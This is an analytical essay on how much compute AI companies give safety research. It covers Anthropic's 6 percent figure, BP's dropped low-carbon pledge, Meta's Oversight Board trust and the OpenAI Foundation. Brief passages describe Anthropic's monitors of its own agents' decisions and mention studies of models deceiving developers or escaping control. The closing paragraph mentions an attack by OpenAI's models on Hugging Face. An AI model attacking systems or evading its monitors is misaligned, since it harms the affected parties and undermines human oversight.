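A company's safety share can change several times over depending on how it counts mixed work. Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute and spends 6 on pure safety research and 20 on projects that serve both safety and capabilities. Its safety share is 6 percent if it leaves out the mixed projects and 26 percent if it counts them all. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition can sort such work perfectly. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss actual capability research,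 because a company facing a limit would have reason to redescribe its projects. Anthropic's count also errs toward treating too much work as capability research.

Reports conflict on what another figure in the post, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 reports that safety took about 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research, which would be twice its share of all research compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research made up 12 percent of all research compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety's share. Both accounts put safety's share of all research compute at 6 percent.

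### One week in July

By Anthropic's definition, safety work got more than a token amount of research compute that week, but less than a fifth. A single week can't show whether the share is rising or falling, and that week's share depended on what else the company was running.

Suppose safety research uses a steady 6 units of compute, a large training run uses 40 and all other research uses 54, so safety's share is 6 percent. When the run ends and its chips go to serving customers, safety's share of research compute rises to 10 percent, although safety research still uses 6 units. If the next run uses 80 units, the share falls to 4.3 percent. The swings may be smaller in practice, since Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, but those runs can be concentrated in a few months.

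Safety research can also use compute unevenly. A team may spend six weeks designing an experiment and then use most of its quarterly compute in a few days. Anthropic chose which week to publish, and although there is no sign that it picked a flattering one, a full quarter's figures would remove the doubt.

A record of the compute that Anthropic's safety researchers used also doesn't show how much they requested and were denied. If they used 6 units, the published share would be the same whether they had asked for 6 and got what they needed, or had asked for 18 and were in much the same position as OpenAI's Superalignment team.

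IT之家 reports that Anthropic regards the measurements as prototypes, and that other developers cannot compare them with their own until there is a common method. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor the figures, and expects the figures to change if developers agree to slow down together.

### Research compute and all compute

The 6 percent is a share of research and development compute, so safety's share of the company's total compute must be smaller. The difference depends on the size of the research budget, which Anthropic's accounts indicate only indirectly. Gan calculates from the filing that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62 and 73 percent respectively, paid for research, model development, internal use and free users.

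If research used 65 percent of all compute, for example, 6 percent of research compute would be 3.9 percent of the total. The figure would be 3 percent if research used half of all compute, and 4.4 percent if it used 73 percent. These are illustrations rather than estimates of what Anthropic spent, because the accounts are in dollars and cover the six months to June, while the safety figure covers a week in July. Safety jobs may also run on cheaper or more expensive chips than the average.

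In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give an invented example of the disclosure they would like AI companies to publish. It divides all of a company's compute as follows.

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% |
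| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

The non-capability research is 4 percent of all compute but 5.9 percent of research compute, almost the same relationship as in the illustration for Anthropic. Including the classifiers would raise the 4 percent to 8. A company with this allocation could therefore accurately report a safety share of 4, 6 or 8 percent, as long as it explained what it had counted.

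Even the smaller share represents a lot of spending on compute. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At 3.9 percent, safety research would have received about $350 million in those six months. The whole company spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

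### What the single pool implies

If Anthropic's compute is a single pool, compute used for safety research can't also serve paying customers. EconoTimes reports that the company's revenue was $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. At most 27 percent of its compute bill, or $2.4 billion, went to serving paying customers, so each dollar of that compute brought in at least $6.70 on average. At that rate, moving 1 percent of all compute, worth about $89 million, from customers to safety would have reduced revenue by about $600 million. The actual loss would probably have been smaller, because the company could have turned away its least valuable business first.

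Anthropic also states in the filing that demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity. Its leaders were therefore probably leaving some customers' demand unmet while at least 73 percent of the compute bill went to research and other uses. This fits winner-picking if they expect the next model to earn more than serving those customers would. The upper limit on customers' share of the bill fell from 38 to 27 percent within about a year, which suggests that research and internal use grew even faster than sales. But the true share may have fallen by less than the upper limit did, or not at all.

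Chips for safety could also come from capability research. In Gan's model, once research takes more than 64 percent of total compute, society loses less if the chips come from research than if they come from customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic's 2026 accounts suggest research is past that threshold, but concedes that the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so research alone could be below it. Anthropic's leadership would also consider the risk of falling behind a rival, and might well prefer to take the chips from customers or leave safety's share where it is.

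### Whether 6 percent understates safety work

Safety research often needs little compute. If 20 of a company's 100 researchers work on safety, and each uses a quarter as much compute as a capability researcher, safety has a fifth of the staff but only 5.9 percent of the research compute. IT之家 reports a similar argument from Anthropic, which says that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute does not measure the company's whole safety effort.

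More compute may also add less than one would expect. Gan assumes that half of what a company learns about safety comes from studying models already in use, which requires no dedicated compute, and that the other half has diminishing returns to compute. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent would then increase the rate of learning by only about a fifth. A company that accepted these assumptions might reasonably hire more safety researchers before giving the existing ones more chips.

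Much safety work also takes place outside the research that Anthropic counted. Training a model to be honest may improve the product, in which case the compute would count as capability research. Anthropic also monitors its own AI agents, which is safety work but mostly operations rather than research. IT之家 reports that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026, of which its real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002 percent. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection and passes the 50 or so most serious to people.

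One weakness in the argument that safety research needs little compute is that researchers who expect to get little design small experiments. Management can then conclude from their requests that they need little, and outsiders can't tell whether a team needs few chips or has learned not to ask for more.

### Whether it overstates safety work

Nobody outside Anthropic has published a check of how the company sorted its projects. The rule strictly excludes mixed work, but somebody has to judge whether a project also improves capability, and that effect may appear only later. If 2 of the 6 units went to methods that the company later used to train stronger models faster, only 4 went to research with no such benefit.

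A single figure also can't show which dangers the research addressed. Studies of how criminals misuse today's models and of how a future model might escape human control could both count as safety, but customers and regulators give a company far more reason to fund the first. The share for research that nobody else would pay for may be well below 6 percent.

The 6 percent figure is probably too low for all of Anthropic's safety work, since it leaves out whole categories, but it may be too high for research into the dangers that the market neglects most. The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent for OpenAI's Superalignment team is not a fair comparison, because it covered one team and was a share of all compute. A rough Anthropic equivalent, about 4 percent of all compute in the illustration above, covers the whole company.

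### Counting publications

Outsiders who can't see a company's compute records can count its publications instead. They usually collect the research posts on its website, have a language model sort the titles into safety, capability and other work, and track safety's share over time. By such a count, safety's share of Anthropic's posts fell between 2021 and 2025 while OpenAI's rose somewhat, roughly the opposite of what the companies' reputations would suggest.

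The count covers only 86 posts from Anthropic and 59 from OpenAI, and the companies' margins of error overlap or nearly do. It also misses much of Anthropic's safety research, which appears only on a separate alignment website. If half of the 86 posts were about safety and the count had missed another 20 safety posts, the true share would be 59 percent instead of 50.

Secrecy distorts the figures more. AI companies seldom publish research that would help rivals build stronger models, but they have less reason to hide safety findings. A company with 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects might publish all 10 safety projects and only 10 of the others, so half of its publications would be about safety. If it published only 5 capability papers the next year, safety's share would rise to two thirds without any change in the research. The apparent decline in Anthropic's safety share could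 mean only that the people who build its coding products have started to write more about them.

Comparisons with Google DeepMind are even less reliable. Its publication index includes much work in other sciences, which lowers safety's share but doesn't show how the company divides effort on its main language models. Counting publications also gives a short post the same weight as a paper that took a large team a year. The counts can show which subjects a company is willing to discuss, but they are very weak evidence about its compute.

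### Who could protect the share

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may fund safety research that doesn't pay for itself. They must balance stockholders' interests against the company's stated purpose, which its filing gives as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. That purpose includes developing AI as well as making it safe, so directors could also cite it to justify a larger capability budget. Delaware law lets only stockholders with a large enough holding sue over the balance, so a safety team would have no claim if its share of compute were halved. Courts also give directors wide latitude in deciding how to strike that balance.

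The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and their backgrounds, according to the filing, range from AI safety and national security to policy and social enterprise. The Trust holds special stock that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Because the board can replace the chief executive, the trustees could in principle insist on a minimum safety share. But they would have to act through the directors, and they would need regular compute figures to notice a problem. The company can also reassign chips within weeks, much faster than trustees can change a board.

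Anthropic's seven founders will hold another special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters put to stockholders, including the election of the remaining directors. Public investors therefore can't vote to make the company spend less on safety. This may matter, because in Scharfstein and Stein's model a chief executive with less to fear from investors has more freedom to support a commercially weak division. But the founders are equally free to cut safety's share of compute if they decide capability research is more urgent.

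Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. On that reading, the Trust can check the founders only while enough employees support it. Employees who care about safety could make that check quite strong, though they also own stock whose value depends on commercial success. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Such trustees might ensure honest accounts and competent management but never ask how much compute the safety researchers have.

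Anthropic also promises to report every year on how far it has met its charter. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) has five parts, the first on solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with commentary from the Trust. An annual report makes it more embarrassing to neglect safety. But a company could still report good research results in a year when it cut the compute for that research, because results often come from work done a year or two earlier.

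### The promise to stop

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its best-known safety promise by dropping the commitment to pause development unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The old policy had linked the development of more capable models to the strength of the company's safeguards. In *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, from the AI Now Institute, Sarah Myers West, who helps lead the institute, says that if Anthropic believed its tools had outgrown its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

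Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument if Anthropic's own research makes the whole industry safer and depends on access to the most capable models. But a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, and it would hurt most when rivals are close behind. An exception for competition therefore removes the promise when outsiders most wanted it. Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of the later securities filing, in which he thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

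The old policy could have affected safety research's share of compute, although it did not mention one. A pause in training would have freed chips from capability research, and safety researchers working to end the pause would have had a strong claim on them. Without the commitment to pause, Anthropic can keep those chips on capability research even when safeguards are behind schedule.

Anthropic rewrote its promise openly, whereas OpenAI described its compute pledge in broader terms a year after making it. Openness lets outsiders see what has changed and object. But neither openness nor the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was already in place, preserved Anthropic's commitment, though the trustees may have agreed with the company's reasons.

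### No promised minimum

Anthropic appears to have promised no minimum share of compute for safety research. The 6 percent is a measurement, so a fall to 2 percent next July would break no pledge. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's post mentions reserving compute for safety only as one example of how developers might use such measurements, along with limits on the share available to AI research agents.

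A promise to keep safety's share of research compute at 6 percent or more would have required no extra spending in the week Anthropic measured, but the required spending would grow with the company. You's figures put compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 at close to $40 billion a year. If research takes 65 percent of that, a 6 percent minimum would reserve about $1.6 billion a year for safety, and four times as much a year later if spending keeps quadrupling. If Anthropic instead promised a fixed dollar amount at the current level, the same growth would reduce safety's share of research compute from 6 percent to 1.5 percent within a year.

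## BP's pledge to spend on low-carbon energy

BP, the British oil company, pledged in August 2020 to spend a stated amount on low-carbon energy each year, which outsiders could check against its accounts. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has made a comparable pledge for safety research. BP repeated the figure to investors, changed its plans in 2023 and withdrew the pledge in February 2025. No law or contract held BP to the figure, so the case is a fairly direct test of how far publicity alone can make a company keep a pledge.

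### The targets and how they changed

In 2019 BP invested about $500 million in low-carbon energy. BP's *Form 6-K* (2020) set out a plan to raise this to $3 billion to $4 billion a year by 2025 and around $5 billion a year by 2030. The planned amounts covered capital spending on renewable electricity, bioenergy, electrification, hydrogen, carbon capture and a few related technologies. BP also expected its oil and gas output to fall by about 40 percent over the decade. One analyst, quoted in BIC Magazine's *bp underscores commitment to energy transition*, called the plan the clearest and most detailed that any oil major had provided.

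BP has revised the plan twice. The table shows BP's output in barrels of oil equivalent a day, a unit that combines oil and gas. Output was 2.6 million barrels a day in 2019.

| Date of plan | Planned spending per year | What the spending covered | Output planned for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | $3–4 billion by 2025, about $5 billion by 2030 | Low-carbon energy and technologies | About 1.5 million |
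| February 2023 | $6–8 billion in 2025, $7–9 billion in 2030 | "Transition growth engines", which included convenience shops | About 2.0 million |
| February 2025 | $1.5–2 billion | Transition businesses, with under $0.8 billion for low-carbon energy | 2.3–2.5 million |

BP (2023) added as much as $8 billion to its planned transition spending up to 2030, and the same amount to oil and gas. It also reduced its planned cut in oil and gas output from 40 percent to 25 percent, a retreat that anyone following only the transition spending would have missed. The 2023 spending figure is hard to compare with the 2020 one, since spending on new forecourt shops now counted towards it.

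In 2023 BP planned to put about half of its transition spending up to 2030 into hydrogen, renewables and power, which works out at $3.4 billion to $4.1 billion a year. The nearest equivalent in BP's *Growing shareholder value* (2025) is an average of less than $0.8 billion a year for low-carbon energy, a cut of more than three quarters. Oil and gas investment rose to about $10 billion a year. It had been about $8.5 billion, according to Edison Group's *bp — Focusing on returns and growth*, which BP pays for. In a footnote to its announcement, BP retired every aim it had first published on 4 August 2020.

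Even $1.5 billion is three times what BP spent on low-carbon energy in 2019, but it is at most half of what the company had promised for 2025.

### After the reset

BP's low-carbon spending is probably still falling. The company wrote down its assets by about $4 billion in the last quarter of 2025, mostly in transition businesses, according to BP (2026). Morningstar's *BP Slashes Net Debt as Earnings Soar* (2026) reports a further write-down of about $4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mainly on the solar company Lightsource bp and on offshore wind. These write-downs mean that BP now expects the assets to earn less than it had assumed.

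Meg O'Neill, who became chief executive in April 2026, has put BP's US biogas business up for sale. In June the company reorganised itself around two main segments, oil and gas (Executive Digest, *BP reorganiza estrutura e reforça aposta no petróleo e gás*, 2026). In July it sold most of its portfolio of clean-energy start-ups (Norman, *BP braces for hit of up to $4.5bn*, 2026). O'Neill is due to present an updated strategy on 15 December 2026 (Financial News, *BP third-quarter underlying profit rises to $8.5bn from $5.7bn*, 2026), and Morningstar, in its report, expects spending on renewables to tighten further.

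### BP's reasons

BP says it misjudged how fast the world would give up oil and gas. Murray Auchincloss, chief executive from 2023 until late 2025, told shareholders that the company's optimism had been misplaced and that "[w]e went too far and too fast" (BP, 2025). He told Fortune that the push into low-carbon energy was "wickedly capital-inefficient" and that BP had chased too many things at once. In *2025 Annual General Meeting*, the chairman, Lund (2025), pointed to events outside the company, including the pandemic, wars, higher interest rates and governments' new worries about energy security.

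BP's forecasts of returns support part of this account. In 2023 it expected renewables to return 6 to 8 percent, before any gain from borrowing. In 2025 it expected more than 15 percent from new oil and gas investment, though it may not have calculated the two figures in quite the same way. BP had also raised the oil price it used for planning from $60 to $70 a barrel, which increased the forecast returns on oil projects.

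A headquarters that picks winners would move money in response to a gap that wide. But the gap can't explain the cuts to bioenergy and vehicle charging, because in 2023 BP expected those businesses to earn more than 15 percent as well. BP seems to have been wrong about at least some of them. According to its annual report, the two main sources of the write-downs it recorded on its low-carbon joint ventures in 2025 were offshore wind and Archaea Energy, a biogas producer it bought in 2022.

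### What analysts and investors added

Outsiders put more weight on the share price. BP lost almost a quarter of its market value in the two years before the reset, while Shell and ExxonMobil gained, according to The Guardian. An analyst in Morningstar's *BP Earnings* blamed the transition strategy for BP's poor performance against rivals that had stayed closer to oil and gas. Critics quoted by the NZ Herald said the strategy left BP badly placed to profit when Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up prices.

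These are inferences, and the timing doesn't fit them perfectly. The two bad years began at about the time BP decided to invest more in oil and gas, so its share price was falling after it had already started to retreat. Investors may have thought the retreat too small, or they may have had other complaints. Debt is a common complaint, but BP's net debt at the end of 2022 was $21.4 billion, its lowest for almost a decade, and BP had put $4.9 billion into transition businesses that year.

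Many also attribute the cuts to the activist hedge fund Elliott Management. Its stake became known in February 2025, and Energy Voice describes it as leading shareholders' demands that BP spend less on low-carbon energy. BP did not mention Elliott when it announced the reset later that month, and Lund said the board had been working on the new direction for a year. If so, Elliott did not start the cuts, though it may have made them deeper or harder to postpone.

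The change of chief executive does not explain the reversal either. BP had already reduced its planned cut in oil output in February 2023, when Bernard Looney, who made the pledge, was still in charge. He resigned later that year, and JPT, an oil industry magazine, presents the reversal as the work of his successor, Auchincloss. But Auchincloss had been Looney's finance chief, and Lund was chairman both when BP made the pledge and when it dropped it. Looney's departure probably made it easier for BP to admit a mistake that its remaining leaders had shared.

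BP has retreated from low-carbon energy after both good and bad years, so a shortage of cash explains little. The oil companies in Lamont's study cut their other businesses after losing oil income, but BP first weakened its plan in early 2023, after a year in which it made an underlying profit of $28 billion. It abandoned the plan after a bad year, when net profit fell from $15.2 billion to $381 million (Fortune (2025)). Now it seems likely to cut again after a quarter in which underlying profit almost quadrupled from a year earlier. This pattern fits winner-picking, since high oil prices bring in more money but also make oil a better use for it.

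The market made low-carbon spending harder to defend, but oil companies still had some choice. BP's rivals faced the same oil price, and Shell cut its transition spending from $5.6 billion in 2023 to about $2.4 billion a year, while TotalEnergies kept its own at about $4.5 billion, according to Edison Group's *Is bp moving faster or slower than its European peers?*

### What publicity achieved

Because BP had published numbers, everyone could see when it departed from them. On the morning of the 2023 revision, S&P Global's *BP to spend up to $16 bil more by 2030* (2023) called it "a major backtrack". BP described the same plan as "leaning further into" its strategy, while the consultancy Wood Mackenzie titled its report "BP leans back from transition". In 2025 BP itself stated the size of the cut, more than $5 billion a year below its previous guidance. By contrast, people who followed OpenAI's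 compute pledge still disagree about what OpenAI owed and when.

The published target may also have helped start the spending. Transition businesses took about 3 percent of BP's investment in 2019 and about 30 percent in 2022. Convenience shops and the purchase of Archaea account for some of the increase, but it is far too large to be explained by definitions alone. BP delivered much of what it had promised while its leaders still believed in the plan.

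Making the pledge public could not sustain belief in it. In its progress report for 2023, BP (2024) still wrote that its net zero ambition had the backing of "our shareholders, employees and board". The reset came about a year later. Environmental campaigners were furious, according to a column in The Guardian, but they had no power over BP's budget. Shareholders did, and many of them wanted BP to spend less on low-carbon energy. Critics can use a public target to show how far a company's spending has fallen short, but activist investors can also use it to identify exactly what to ask the company to cut.

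BP's wording in 2020 left it room to drop its low-carbon pledge. It wrote that it "aims" to spend $5 billion a year on low-carbon energy, but that it had a "commitment" to return at least 60 percent of surplus cash to shareholders by buying back shares. BP replaced the shareholder policy too in 2025, and by October 2026 it had stopped its quarterly buybacks to pay down debt, so firmer wording would probably not have saved the low-carbon target.

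### Whether BP should have kept the promise

There is a serious case that BP was right to break its pledge. The money belonged to shareholders, and about $8 billion of write-downs in two quarters, most of them on transition businesses, suggest that BP had been spending it badly. If the pledge had been binding, BP would have had to keep building wind farms after learning that they would lose money. Investors who want to own a wind business can also buy shares in a specialist developer, which may well build wind farms more cheaply than BP can. BP had warned in 2023 that all its investments would still have to meet its criteria for returns.

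This defence works better for some kinds of news than for others. Suppose a company has pledged $5 billion to wind power, expecting a return of 8 percent, when oil returns 10. If turbine costs rise and the expected return on wind falls to 3 percent, wind has become a poor investment and the company has a good reason to reconsider the pledge. If wind still returns 8 percent but oil now returns 15, wind is as good an investment as it was when the company made the pledge, but keeping the pledge costs an extra $250 million a year in forgone profit. A pledge meant to protect wind from competition with oil only works if it holds in this second case.

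Offshore wind and biogas disappointed BP at the same time as oil became more attractive, and its explanations do not separate the two reasons. BP could have separated them in advance by stating, for example, that it would cut low-carbon spending if expected returns fell below a certain level, but not because oil prices had risen. Outsiders could then have checked which condition it was relying on. An AI company could word a compute pledge the same way, so that it could drop safety research that had stopped producing results, but not research whose chips had become more valuable to the product team.

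### Limits of the comparison with compute

BP's spending is much easier to check than an AI company's use of chips. Auditors examine its accounts, the notes show write-downs by segment, and a wind farm is hard to relabel as an oil field. But BP still changed the category its target covered within three years. Its accounts also have gaps. *What investors should expect from BP's response to resolution 24*, by the Australian shareholder group ACCR, argues that investors still can't test whether the $10 billion a year BP now spends on oil and gas will earn an acceptable return. An AI company publishes no audited record of which team used its chips, so a similar retreat could go unnoticed for a long time.

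BP also presented its pledge as good for shareholders as well as society, so poor returns undermined one of the main reasons it had given for making it. A safety pledge is easier to defend in this respect, because a company that funds safety research to prevent harm to outsiders has not forecast any revenue from it. But BP can keep funding profitable vehicle chargers after dropping its target, while a company that dropped a safety pledge would have no similar financial reason to keep funding research that brings in no money.

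## Meta's Oversight Board trust and the OpenAI Foundation

BP could cut its low-carbon spending because it still held the money. A company can make a firmer commitment by giving resources to someone else before it has a reason to want them back. Facebook, now Meta, did this in 2019 for its Oversight Board, whose outside experts rule on whether the company was right to remove or keep individual posts. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds a very large stake in the company and has promised to spend part of it on reducing the risks of AI.

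### How Meta's trust works

An ordinary trust has a grantor who gives the money, a trustee who manages it and beneficiaries who receive it. Facebook used a less common type allowed under Delaware law, which is set up to serve a purpose (Business Law Today, 2019). A trust company holds the money, and individual trustees oversee how the Oversight Board spends it. The trust also owns a small company that employs the board's staff and signs contracts with its members, so none of them work for Meta.

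Facebook initially funded the Oversight Board's trust with $130 million, which Harris expected to last about six years (*An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board*, 2019). Under the original agreement (Facebook, *Oversight Board Trust*, 2019), the trust is irrevocable, and Facebook gave up all interest in whatever it paid in. If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer serve its purpose, the remaining money goes to groups that protect free expression. Meta helps choose those groups but gets none of the money back.

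Although the trust is called irrevocable, Meta kept power over its trustees. Under the current agreement (Oversight Board, 2025), Meta appoints the individual trustees and names their chair. Trustees serve an initial two-year term, then renewable three-year terms. Meta can tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, in the last six months of any term or the first twelve months of a renewed one. A trustee in a renewed term is therefore protected from such a demand for only 18 of 36 months. An amendment in December 2025 appears to have extended the window at the start of renewed terms from six months to twelve.

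The trust has six individual trustees: Stephen Neal (chair), Kristina Arriaga, Cherine Chalaby, Catherine O'Regan, Robert Post and Marie Wieck. Their basic pay is $200,000 a year, so they have some reason to avoid displeasing Meta.

### Meta's later payments

Meta has added to the trust three times.

| Year | Contribution | How long it was meant to last |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million | About six years |
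| 2022 | $150 million | No end date given |
| 2024 | $30 million | Through 2027 |
| 2026 | $13 million | Through 2028 |

The Oversight Board announced the 2022 payment as irrevocable too. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) describes the 2024 payment as a single contribution of $30 million, while Reuters reports a commitment of at least $30 million a year for three years. Both accounts could be right if the larger figure was the board's planned budget and the trust's savings covered the rest.

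In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza presented the 2026 payment as a renewal of Meta's support but didn't give the amount, which Reuters reported as $13 million. The payment extended the board's funding by one year. If it had to cover all of 2028, the board would have less than half of $30 million to spend that year.

According to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, which is based on unnamed sources, Meta told board members that it might stop funding the board after 2028. It had already cut funding significantly in 2026 and signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028. Staff expected another round of layoffs, following what the board's annual report called "targeted budget cuts" in 2024. Meta was looking for savings to help pay for its AI infrastructure.

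Meta reduced its support by giving less when it came time to add money, without taking back any it had already given. The trust still slowed the decline, because the board has funding through 2028, which gives it at least two years to find another sponsor or wind down in an orderly way. OpenAI's Superalignment team had no similar funding to fall back on when the company disbanded it.

### What Meta still controls

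The trust protects money that Meta has already given. Most of what the board needs in order to be useful still depends on Meta.

| What the board needs | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Use of money already in the trust | The trustees and the managers of the board's company |
| New money | Meta alone |
| Wider powers under the board's charter | Meta, most trustees and most board members must all agree |
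| Referrals of difficult cases | Meta, though users can also appeal |
| Compliance with rulings on single posts | Meta, which has stated that it intends to comply |
| Adoption of broader recommendations | Meta, which must reply within 60 days but may refuse |

Under the charter rule, Meta also can't narrow the board's powers without the agreement of most of the board's members. But Meta can make the board less important without amending the charter. Platformer's sources said that Meta had been sending it fewer cases and policy questions. The board would still have work, since users filed nearly all of the 558,235 appeals in 2024 and Meta referred only eight cases, but it might hear less about the decisions that Meta found hardest.

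The board counts 74 percent of its 317 recommendations as implemented, in progress, or described by Meta as work it already does. That last category makes the figure a poor measure of the board's influence, because Meta would have done that work anyway. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) gives Meta's own tally as 326 recommendations answered.

The board depends on Meta for new money but still criticises it. In October 2026, it faulted the company for removing posts about the American "No Kings" protests and an election in Brazil, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026). Meta blamed technical glitches.

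The trustees also have some bargaining power. The 2019 agreement tied the trust to Facebook's content, but the current one covers "one or more online platforms". Platformer reports that one option under discussion was for the trust to break with Meta and set up a body to do similar work for other companies.

### The OpenAI Foundation's stake and powers

A trust that receives fixed sums shrinks relative to a growing company. The OpenAI Foundation avoids this problem because it owns shares in OpenAI. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* reports that OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in an October 2025 restructuring, while the nonprofit kept ultimate control. The Foundation received a stake of about 26 percent and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Claw Times valued the stake at about $130 billion.

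The Foundation could therefore afford a great deal of safety research. One percent of $130 billion is $1.3 billion, or about 8 percent of OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025. But the Foundation would first have to sell shares, which would reduce its ownership of the company.

The OpenAI Foundation's power over directors matters more for compute inside OpenAI. The Foundation could appoint a board that insisted on a minimum share of compute for safety research, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could at Anthropic. But Altman's quick return after the nonprofit fired him in 2023 showed that its power is limited in practice.

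### What the Foundation has spent

The OpenAI Foundation has committed a combined $25 billion to curing diseases and "AI resilience". In March 2026 it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in these two areas, in jobs and the economy, and in community programmes.

Almost none of the OpenAI Foundation's money went to safety research in 2025. *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026), an article labeled as AI-written from public information, puts the foundation's grants that year at about $41 million. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* confirms that $40.5 million went to 208 American community groups that December. If both figures are right, only about half a million dollars was left for everything else, including safety research.

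Spending has since grown quickly. The same AI-written article reports that the Foundation has approved $1 billion in commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes another $50 million for 163 community nonprofits that followed in October.

These totals don't show how much went to safety research. The OpenAI Foundation defines AI resilience as practical technical solutions for "maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks", which could include protecting hospitals from hackers as well as studying whether a model deceives its developers. The foundation could keep its $25 billion pledge, which combines this category with medicine, while funding very little safety research.

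### Doubts about its independence

Critics of the restructuring, including the consumer group Public Citizen, argued that the nonprofit would control the company only on paper. Their main evidence was that the Foundation's board and the company's board had nearly the same members. If the Foundation's directors wanted to demand more compute for safety, most of them would also sit on the board receiving that demand.

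The Foundation's stake in OpenAI also creates a conflict for its directors. A 10 percent fall in the value of a $130 billion stake would cost the Foundation $13 billion, more than half of what it has pledged to spend. A director who wanted OpenAI to move chips from products to safety research would have to consider that this might leave the Foundation less money for curing diseases. Meta's trustees don't face this conflict over money already in the trust, because that money doesn't depend on Meta's profits.

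OpenAI responds that the Foundation's legal powers are real and that a safety committee of its board can stop a model's release. One member, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sat only on the nonprofit's board when the restructuring took effect. The Foundation has also been recruiting its own scientists and grantmakers, according to its hiring notice. It lets community groups use their grants for any company's AI tools or none. Separate staff should make the Foundation's grants more independent of OpenAI, but they do little to make its directors more willing to overrule the company.

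### Why compute is harder to give away

A trust can keep dollars in a bank for years, but chips need a data centre, electricity and engineers, and they become outdated. A trust for safety compute would therefore probably hold money and rent compute as needed, which would expose it to changes in rental prices. Suppose it has $100 million, spends $25 million a year for four years, and pays $1 million for a unit of compute in the first year.

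| Price of compute | Units bought over four years |
|---|---|
| Falls by 30 percent a year | 185 |
| Stays the same | 100 |
| Rises by 20 percent a year | 78 |

The trust could instead prepay for 100 units at today's price. It would overpay if prices fell, but it would be protected in a shortage, which is also when an AI company would most want to take compute from its safety researchers. The contract would need to let the trust use newer chips as they arrived, because the original ones might be outdated by the fourth year.

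Meta's trust lets the company take out any asset if it puts in another that the individual trustees judge to be of equal value. The clause is there for tax reasons and does no harm when the asset is cash, but it would be dangerous in a compute trust. The company could take back chip-hours during a shortage and leave money that couldn't buy replacements in time for an experiment.

Access to models is a harder problem than the price of compute. Researchers who rent enough chips can study models whose weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, are public, but they need the developer's permission to study an unreleased model. The developer has a legitimate reason for caution, because copying the weights to an outside data centre makes them easier to steal. If the research has to run on the developer's own systems, however, the developer can delay or stop it.

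Altman said OpenAI would give outside safety evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive.

### Credits, contracts and outside institutes

Prepaid cloud credits are the simplest way to put compute outside an AI company's control. The company would pay a cloud provider, which would owe the computing time directly to an outside institute. The Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK's AI Security Institute launched in 2025, works somewhat like this. It offers researchers grants and cloud computing from Amazon Web Services, but no right to study a developer's unreleased models.

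A contract between the AI company and an institute could cover access to both chips and models. Unlike an internal safety team, the institute could sue if the company broke the contract. The contract would have to state how many chip-hours the company owed each quarter, on what kind of chip, and how soon the institute could test a new model after the company began using it.

Even then, the company might find it profitable to break the contract and pay compensation. If it used $50 million of the promised compute to serve customers instead, it would take in $335 million, at the $6.70 of revenue per dollar of compute implied by Anthropic's accounts. Courts usually award the injured party what it lost and are reluctant to enforce a much larger penalty, so damages might come to little more than the $50 million. An institute would be safer if a cloud provider already owed it the chips and the AI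 company had to supply only the models.

Existing arrangements are mostly small or involve only money. In November 2026 OpenAI pledged $2 million to an outside network studying AI and children, whose researchers keep control of their conclusions and may publish negative results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That money comes from outside OpenAI, but Stan writes that the next, much larger round of such funding depends on two AI companies' stock market listings. An outside funder can therefore still have a stake in the industry's success.

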